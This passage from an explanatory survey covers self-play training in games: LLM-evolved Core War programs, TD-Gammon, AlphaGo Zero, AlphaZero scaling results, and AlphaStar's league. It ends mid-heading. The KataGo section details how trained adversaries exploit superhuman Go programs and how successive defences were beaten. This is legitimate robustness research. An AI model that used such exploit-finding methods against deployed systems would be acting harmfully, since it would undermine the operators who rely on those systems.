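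Within each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. It received a short manual for the game's programming language and a request to improve the program, but no results from previous battles. Its weights never changed, so any improvement was in the programs. The search sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best warrior of each kind. This prevented one successful design from taking over, as had happened in Hillis's first runs. When Kumar and colleagues removed this protection, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

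The first experiment used fixed opponents, with a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 89% of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win, and for 96%, at least one could win or tie. But the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 28% of them, because most had learned to defeat the one opponent they trained against. Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution did far worse, each beating 1.7% on average.

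They then made 96 runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. Evolution within a run used no human warrior except the starting one. On average, the share of human warriors that a champion could beat or tie rose over the rounds. One of the best champions beat 80.1% of them and beat or tied 84.5%. These results are evidence of improvement against opponents from outside the run. However, later champions were also the product of a longer search, and the paper doesn't compare them with warriors from an equally long search against a fixed opponent or a fixed group of opponents.

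Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among groups of three champions when new warriors had to face the last ten champions instead of only the latest one. Yet performance against human-written warriors also improved in the runs that used only the latest champion, possibly because every search started with copies of all the earlier champions and could build on their designs.

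### A ceiling or a loss of variety

As the rounds went on, champions from different runs behaved more alike, as measured by each warrior's list of scores against the human warriors. Behaviour within each run also changed less from one round to the next. The programs' code, however, remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compared this to convergent evolution, in which mammals and insects evolved eyes independently.

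The runs may have been approaching the same ceiling. This would fit the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which there are many styles of middling play but few of excellent play. The runs had no contact, so a design could not have spread between them as designs spread across Hillis's grid. The warriors also improved as they became more alike, whereas a collapse would normally reduce performance.

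But part of the similarity would follow from success alone. If two warriors each beat 80% of the same opponents, at least 60% of those opponents must lose to both. If each beats only 28%, there might be no opponent that loses to both. The slowing within each run is also weak evidence of a ceiling, as the researchers partly acknowledge. As Miconi argued about archives in general, the task changes less and less as old opponents accumulate, whether or not better warriors exist.

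All 96 runs also used the same language model, the same instructions and the same way of sorting warriors. If GPT-4.1 mini tends to write certain kinds of warrior, separate runs could produce similar ones even if other kinds would be just as good. The variety in the code is some evidence against this, but the researchers compared code by using another language model to convert its text into numbers, so two programs might look different partly because of their labels and comments. Repeating the experiment with a different model writing the programs would be a better test. Early trials with larger models did not improve performance much, but the paper does not report whether those models produced the same behaviour.

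The convergence was also weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. If the trend they fitted continued, complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Even the most impressive champion, which beat 80.1% of the human warriors, lost to 15.5% of them. The published averages do not show whether champions from different runs lost to the same human warriors, which would suggest a shared blind spot, or to different ones, which would suggest that the runs had kept some useful variety. The researchers also did not train new attackers against the final champions to see how easily the champions could be beaten.

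## AlphaGo Zero: from random moves to superhuman Go

While many coevolution experiments of the 1990s cycled or stalled, TD-Gammon came close to the level of the best human backgammon players through self-play. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the expected result from each position, and the program chose the move with the best estimate. After every move, training shifted the estimates for earlier positions towards the latest estimate, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between people. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Later versions also received hand-designed features, and one of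 them, version 2.1, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

A year later, Pollack and Blair argued in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that much of this success came from backgammon itself. Their far simpler learning method created a challenger by making small random changes to the champion network, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won enough games, the method moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 generations, the champion won about 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a strong program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences.

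Pollack and Blair thought that backgammon keeps a self-taught player from settling into a mediocre stable state, as other self-taught players do. The dice force both sides into positions they would not otherwise reach, draws are impossible, and a single roll late in the game can reverse who is ahead. Two copies of a program therefore cannot easily fall into a routine that hides their weaknesses. Pollack and Blair did not claim that their player was as good as TD-Gammon, so the experiment doesn't show that Tesauro's learning method was unimportant.

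Go has no dice, so two copies of a program could play the same game over and over. DeepMind's first Go programs did not start from nothing, because they learned to predict human experts' moves before playing against themselves. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Its successor, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started from random moves and used no human games.

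### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loop in which a neural network guides a search and the search results train the network. The network receives the current stone positions, those from the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. It produces a list p of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also produces a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where a value near 1 means a likely win.

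Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. The search makes 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At every step along the way it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to it so far, and c controls how much the search explores. The total counts visits to all the moves available in that position. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search includes this estimate in the average for every move on the path.

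Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from the current position. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has a probability of only 0.1 and an average of 0.05, but only 4 visits, so its total is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B turns out well, its average rises and it gets more visits; otherwise the search soon returns to A.

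Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program draws its move at random from π, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move has some chance of being tried. This adds some of the variety that dice add in backgammon. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, and every position in the game receives a label z, which is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 otherwise.

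Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared difference between the network's estimate and the actual result. If the network gave the eventual winner an estimate of 0.2, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the search put all its visits on a move to which the network gave a probability of 0.25, the term is 1.39. Raising that probability to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.69. The last term, in which k is a small constant, discourages large weights so that the network doesn't simply memorise its training games.

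After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about once in fifty attempts. The best network then played both sides of the next 25,000 games. The program trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games, or 20 such batches, but kept no archive of old opponents.

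### Why search is a better teacher than the current policy

When a program learns only from who won, training reinforces every move the winner made, including the mistakes. Tree search compares many moves in the same position, so the network gets a separate training target for each turn.

The search also accounts for later moves. Suppose the network gives a high probability to capturing a few stones, although the capture loses a larger group five moves later. The first simulations follow the capture, but once they reach the loss, the capture's average value falls and the search turns to other moves. The network learns from this to give the capture a low probability, so the next search spends fewer simulations on it and can explore other lines further ahead, which produces better training targets.

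AlphaGo Zero's training was more demanding than simple self-play in rock-paper-scissors, because a move had to hold up against the best replies the search could find for the opponent, including replies the current network would rarely play. The simulations also drew on information from outside the network, because near the end of a game they reached finished positions, where the rules give the exact result. Once the network could judge late positions, searches from slightly earlier ones could use those judgements, so accurate estimates spread backwards through the game.

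Even at the end of training, the network played much worse on its own than with search. With five seconds of search per move, the finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185. When it played the network's highest-probability move without searching, its rating was 3,055. The searches used in training took only about 0.4 seconds, so they probably improved on the network's play by less, but the network could still learn from them.

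Search does not correct every error in the network, because it uses the network to choose which moves to visit most and to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers later trained adversaries that beat other superhuman Go programs.

### Two training runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days | 40 days |
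| Size of network | 20 residual blocks | 40 residual blocks |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps (2,048 positions each) | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

Updating the network took 64 graphics processors and 19 servers. Producing the games must have taken far more computing power. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game lasts 80 seconds, so playing 4.9 million games in three days requires running about 1,500 at once. Playing a match took much less computing power. AlphaGo Zero used one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

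AlphaGo Master was a stronger opponent than AlphaGo Lee. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed features. In January 2017 it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In a tournament among the programs, the AlphaGo Zero from the second run rated 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858, AlphaGo Lee 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144. A lead of 327 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 87%, close to AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins in its 100-game match against AlphaGo Master. Silver and colleagues anchored the scale with the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games among AlphaGo programs would have been unrealistically high.

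The 100–0 result came partly from a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same stored games, the newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and using one network for both the move probabilities and the win estimate added about 600 more.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly what self-play contributed. They trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games, and combined it with the same kind of search. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the first run. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random moves. Predicting moves in a collection of human games is a fixed task, and getting better at it can improve play only up to a point. Self-play produced better games to learn from as the network improved. The comparison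 would have tested the claim about adaptive opponents more directly if the human-trained network had trained against a fixed opponent instead.

### Human corner sequences, found and dropped

The games from the first run show the kind of changing challenge that Leibo and colleagues called an autocurriculum. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive, claiming territory and building influence over the board. Ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned to read them much later than Silver and colleagues expected.

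Human experts have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero discovered five common ones during training, and the sequences it played most often kept changing. At ten hours, it most often played a weak corner sequence. At 47 hours, it most often played the "3-3 invasion", which is also common in professional play. Later it found a variation that people had not known, and came to play that one more often.

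Changing preferences could also be a sign of cycling, but Silver and colleagues reported that the program's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. They computed this rating from games between successive versions, but also tested those versions against older programs with known ratings. These results and the match against AlphaGo Lee make it more likely that AlphaGo Zero dropped human sequences because it had found better ones.

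### How the rating curve bends

AlphaGo Zero improved quickly at first and then much more slowly. In the first run, it passed AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 after 36 hours. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, rate Crazy Stone, an older program far better than random play, at about 1,900, so the run had gained more than 1,800 points by then, or over 1,200 a day. The second run finished about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee. If it also passed AlphaGo Lee within two days, it gained fewer than 40 points a day after that. This comparison is only rough because the two runs used different networks.

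The bend doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero was running out of things to learn about Go. Silver and colleagues reduced the size of the adjustments to the network during training, and for the last four-fifths of the second run they were a hundredth of their original size. The network may also have been too small. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, took the long, nearly flat end of the curve as a possible sign of this. Extrapolating from their experiments on smaller games, they estimated that a network up to 100 times larger might have become stronger with the same computation. They warned that the extrapolation might not hold, because Go is much larger than those games and AlphaGo Zero used a different type of network.

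### AlphaZero and drawn games

In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which applied AlphaZero, a simplified version of the method, to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and always played against its latest network. Self-play of this form cycles in rock-paper-scissors, but AlphaZero performed similarly in all the independent training runs.

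The researchers trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours and the shogi program Elmo after 2 hours. In the final matches, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

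AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess, and they mention the common belief that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, even a perfect player can win only when its opponent makes a mistake. Against a program that drew 80% of the games and lost the rest, a perfect player would score 60% and rate only about 70 points higher.

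Frequent draws limit ratings in chess more than the game's difficulty might suggest, and they leave a program near that limit with fewer decisive games to learn from. But they don't prove that either program plays perfectly, because both may overlook the same winning moves. The number of draws also depends partly on how balanced the starting position is. Both programs lost more games when matches began from openings that favoured one side.

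### What each tenfold increase in computation buys

Researchers can measure the ceiling directly in games small enough for a computer to play perfectly. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared the best rating achieved with each amount of training computation.

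On every board, the best rating stayed near the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and finally levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Each model also levelled off, and small ones did so before reaching perfect play. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the network is too small or that play is already perfect. An experimenter can tell which only by trying a larger network or a perfect opponent.

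Enlarging the board by one row and one column widened the rating gap between random and perfect play by about 500 points, but multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If this continued, an 11×11 board would need 49 times as much computation as a 9×9 board. Jones also found that training could replace some of the search done during a match. On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times as much training kept the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search.

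Neumann and Gros found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five pieces. They scored playing strength so that the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds of winning. Elo ratings are 400 times the logarithm of this score. With the best network size for each budget, strength grew as computation to the power 0.55 in both games, or about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase. That is less than half of Jones's figure for Hex. A player with twice its opponent's computation would win 59% of games.

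With ample training, playing strength in these games grew as about the 0.88 power of network size, so a network ten times larger gained roughly 350 rating points. The best network size grew as about the 0.62 power of computation, so with ten times the computation, the best network was about four times as large. In Connect Four, the trend stopped when the programs came within 10 rating points of a perfect player. Because the exponents were similar, Neumann and Gros thought some class of games might share them, but nobody yet knew which games belonged to that class.

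These results also help explain why AlphaGo Zero's rating curve flattens. If a program gains the same number of points each time its training computation is multiplied by ten, it gains as much between the first and tenth days as between the tenth and hundredth. Its rating can keep rising until it approaches perfect play, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computation as the last.

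In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero on checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. Ratings rose with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. In Oware, this decline began well below perfect play, since programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

The researchers suspect the problem comes from how these games end. Both sides lose pieces until few are left, so training games keep arriving at the same small set of late positions. In Oware, larger networks judged these endings better and openings worse, although search could solve the endings easily and good openings mattered more. The largest network first improved at judging early positions, then lost some of that ability later in training. The explanation remains uncertain, and removing late positions from the training data did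 not solve the problem. Go games usually end with many stones on the board, so they don't converge on a few endings.

### Why plain self-play was enough in Go

AlphaGo Zero needed the exact rules of Go for its search as well as for its games. The rules specified which moves were legal and what position each would produce, so the program could look ahead through thousands of positions without playing them out against an opponent. If it had had to learn the rules from experience, errors in its model of the game could have led it to learn strategies that worked in the model but not in real Go. The rules also stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight. This helped but was not essential, since AlphaZero did without it.

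Both players in Go can see the whole board, so a search can start from the actual position. A poker program must consider every hand its opponent might hold, and the value of a bet depends on how often the program would make the same bet with other hands. A perfect Go player never needs to be unpredictable, because every finite game with perfect information has a best strategy that plays one fixed move in each position. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that cycles still exist among Go strategies, but a program that looks ahead may avoid many of them. Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games with perfect information.

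Every training game also ended with a definite result that was easy to compute. No person had to judge the 29 million games, so no judging mistakes entered the training data. White received 7.5 points for moving second, and the half-point made draws impossible. Under the rules people normally use, however, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, as a beginner's game may. The researchers therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor rules, which give an exact score for any final position, and used Chinese rules for the matches.

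## KataGo: superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

Researchers outside DeepMind could not run AlphaGo Zero to look for weaknesses, but they could run KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learns by playing itself with a tree search. Wu added training targets, such as which player will own each point, and an input that marks stones a ladder could capture. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two earlier open AlphaZero-style programs, after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one V100 graphics processor. By June 2022, its strongest network had trained for the equivalent of at least 15,881 V100 days, on about 57 million games.

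Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that, without search, this KataGo network plays like a weak professional. They estimated that with 512 visits (steps of tree search) per move, its Elo rating is about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. They then trained a program that beat it almost every time but lost to novices.

### Training only to beat KataGo

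Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained an attacker from random weights to beat it. The attacker used much the same learning method as KataGo, with two changes. First, it trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Second, whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it took the move from KataGo's network. The search therefore favored moves that work against KataGo's likely reply, whereas an ordinary search favors moves that work against a strong reply. The method approximates a best response, so the attacker's results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

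A random player would lose every game to a superhuman one and learn little, so the attacker began against an early, weak version of KataGo. It moved to later versions as it started winning, and finally faced the latest version, which was given more and more search.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It left stray stones in a large area that KataGo seemed to control, and KataGo passed as if it had won. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp-Taylor rules the stray stones kept the area from counting for KataGo. This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but lost all 1,000 games once the researchers barred KataGo from passing early.

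They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play. It also beat the unpatched version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

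Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and less than 2% as many games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The attacker was nevertheless bad at Go. A co-author who was a novice beat it, and it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server. Under the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, far beyond any human, so no single rating can describe its results against both KataGo and beginners.

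### A ring of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group and are captured together. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

The attacker first places a small group that looks dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside, which any amateur would do, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring and wins.

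In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. In typical games, its estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often one move before.

Wu hypothesises that information about liberties travels round the ring inside the network, which cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this hypothesis. They took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The best move and the fate of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions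 very differently.

More search corrects some of these mistakes. Of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the attacker learned to set traps that took more moves to play out. In five positions from games the attacker won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

People can use the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The attack also beat Leela Zero, and other players used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

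The trained attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either and its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than theirs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat those programs. The weakness therefore doesn't come only from some detail of KataGo's training.

### Why self-play left the gap

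Rings are rare in normal Go, and copies of KataGo playing each other gain little from making them. The attacker gives up most of the board early to set its trap, a strategy that would lose against an opponent that judged the ring correctly. The random noise in AlphaZero-style searches can prompt only occasional unusual moves, but this plan takes more than a hundred moves.

Even when a ring appears in self-play, both sides use the same network, so the player who could attack the ring also evaluates it as safe and probably plays elsewhere. The ring then survives, and the result of the game does not correct the network's evaluation. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search provided better training targets than the network alone, but here the search depends on a network that gives the wrong value to most of the positions the search reaches.

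Ratings from games between versions of KataGo could not reveal a mistake that all the versions shared. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. A rating anchored to human players shows how a program does against people who are trying to play well, and this attacker was not trying to do that.

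### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions taken from the attack. This was enough for the May 2023 network, when it used search, to win all 400 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. The attacker still won by capturing a ring of stones, but the ring was now in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

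*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each program. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation as a percentage of the defender's, using a newer estimate that lowers the original attacker's figure from 14% to 10%.

| Defending program | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's computation |
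|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training data in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the ring attack that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 3%. But Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more processor-days to train the 2023 attacker to use a bigger ring and win 75% of games.

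For the second defence, they alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 network. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. With a moderate amount of search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, which is historical progress in Miconi's terms. The defender's training data included games from every previous round, much like an archive of old opponents. The last attacker still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits.

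The final defender was also weaker at ordinary Go. The original June 2022 network beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. Learning to defend may not explain all of the lost strength, because the researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training.

The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might make it hard to judge large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, entirely on its own self-play games. They estimated that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original attacker won 2.5% at 512 visits. The attacker's share of computation is so high because the transformer had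 trained for far less time than KataGo, and a deeper transformer might do better. But convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, although they did not rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. The project began releasing larger, stronger networks that same month, and its public training run continued in 2025. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, from December 2025, still cites the attack on KataGo as a leading example of how vulnerable trained game players can be. The published tests do not show whether today's networks would withstand a newly trained attacker, but the earlier patches give little reason to assume they would.

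### How much skill KataGo really has

KataGo's training did not produce global progress in Miconi's strict sense, which means improvement against all possible opponents. Without search, a very early version of KataGo resisted the finished ring attack better than the June 2022 network did. This advantage first appeared midway through the attacker's training, when the attacker was capturing large groups that were often not rings. Wang and colleagues think the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the large group, even though it recognized the trap no better than the later network. If so, KataGo became much stronger overall but lost a habit that had protected it from at least that earlier form of the attack.

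The result also complicates the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rare among the strongest players. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so this cycle spans nearly the full range of skill. None of the board-game agents in the spinning-top study had trained to beat one particular strong player.

KataGo is still strong against opponents outside its training pool. It beats independently trained programs, and people who don't know the attack have almost no chance against it. Its average strength improved against nearly everyone who tries to play Go well. Its worst-case strength, which the attacks measure, improved much less.

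It is harder to say whether more varied opponents would remove this weakness. KataGo needed fairly little compute to learn to defend against any fixed attack, and the nine rounds did make some attacks harder. One new attacker, trained from an early version of the original attacker that didn't yet use rings, won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker had gone on from that early version to win 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the undefended KataGo.

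But the defenders seem to have learned particular kinds of ring instead of the general idea. Human players can see that the variants are all the same trap. The nine rounds were also a poor test of variety, because all the attackers descended from the original one and used rings. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so covering many more variants this way would require a lot more of it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a search that uses less computation. It looks for varied situations in which a fixed agent fails, without training an attacker.

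Both teams suggested that training with a population of different opponents, as in PSRO, might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, but neither tried it on Go. DeepMind had already built such a population for StarCraft II, with some members trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

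## AlphaStar: training a league of players for StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, usually for two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army, and tries to win by destroying all the opponent's buildings. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the game, in a population of players called a league. In 2019, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest of seven divisions on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

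### Why plain self-play struggles

StarCraft units counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do, so an army that beats one opponent can lose to another that is no stronger overall. A program that trains only against its latest version can therefore cycle through the same strategies without improving. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reports that even fictitious self-play, which trains against a mixture of all past versions, did not produce strong players.

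Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to send units to find out what an opponent is planning, which is called scouting. A weak plan can win if the opponent doesn't notice it in time.

The game also offers far more choices than Go. At each step AlphaStar picks a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before looking again, which gives about 10^26 possibilities. It makes thousands of these choices before it learns whether it has won. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) introduced a research version of the game, and standard reinforcement learning agents reached roughly a novice's level on small exercises but made no significant progress in the full game. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar had no tree search to correct its mistakes.

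Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give an example of how this makes new strategies hard to find. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will do worse at first because it doesn't yet know how to control them, so training will steer it back to ground units. It would have to carry out a long, precise plan by chance to discover that aircraft are worth building.

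### Starting from human games

Vinyals and colleagues therefore started with imitation. For each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and buildings), they trained a network to predict players' actions. The data came from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 games that highly rated players had won. Before any training against other agents, these networks ranked above 84% of human players.

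Human games also shaped the reinforcement learning that followed. Training rewarded each agent for winning and penalized it when its action probabilities moved away from those of the human-trained network. In some games, a main agent also received a summary of the strategy used in one human game, such as the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and earned extra reward for following it. This kept the agent practising strategies it might otherwise have dropped because they took longer to learn. In the test matches, AlphaStar received no summary and chose its own strategy.

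### Three roles in the league

The league had 12 learning agents. The training system regularly saved frozen copies of them, called players, which stayed in the league as opponents.

| Role | Number | Opponents | When the system saves a copy | Reset to the human-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 (one per race) | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
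| Main exploiter | 3 (one per race) | Current main agents, or earlier copies of them for easier practice | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | 6 (two per race) | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

The main agents are the ones that eventually play against people, so they have to do well against everyone. A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, even if its strategy would fail against other opponents. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing flaws in their game instead of trying to become the best player.

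### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents by how hard they are to beat, so that a strong agent doesn't waste games on players it almost always beats. Agent A faces past player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum covers every player C that A might face. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, and a larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. The league also uses f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength, for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling.

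Suppose an agent has four past opponents, and p is 2:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share of games if all are equally likely | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

If the agent practises against the last opponent until it wins 80% of those games, that opponent's share of games under (1 − x)² falls to 13%, and the opponent it beats half the time gets 83%.

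The weighting matters most when one player has found a rare counter-strategy. Suppose an agent beats each of 899 past players 95% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time. If opponents were chosen with equal probability, it would meet the exploiter in about one game in 900 and could keep losing to it with almost no effect on its average win rate. If they are weighted by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against each opponent, it meets the exploiter in 26% of its games. Training then pushes the agent to improve its worst results instead of its average.

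### Why exploiters start again

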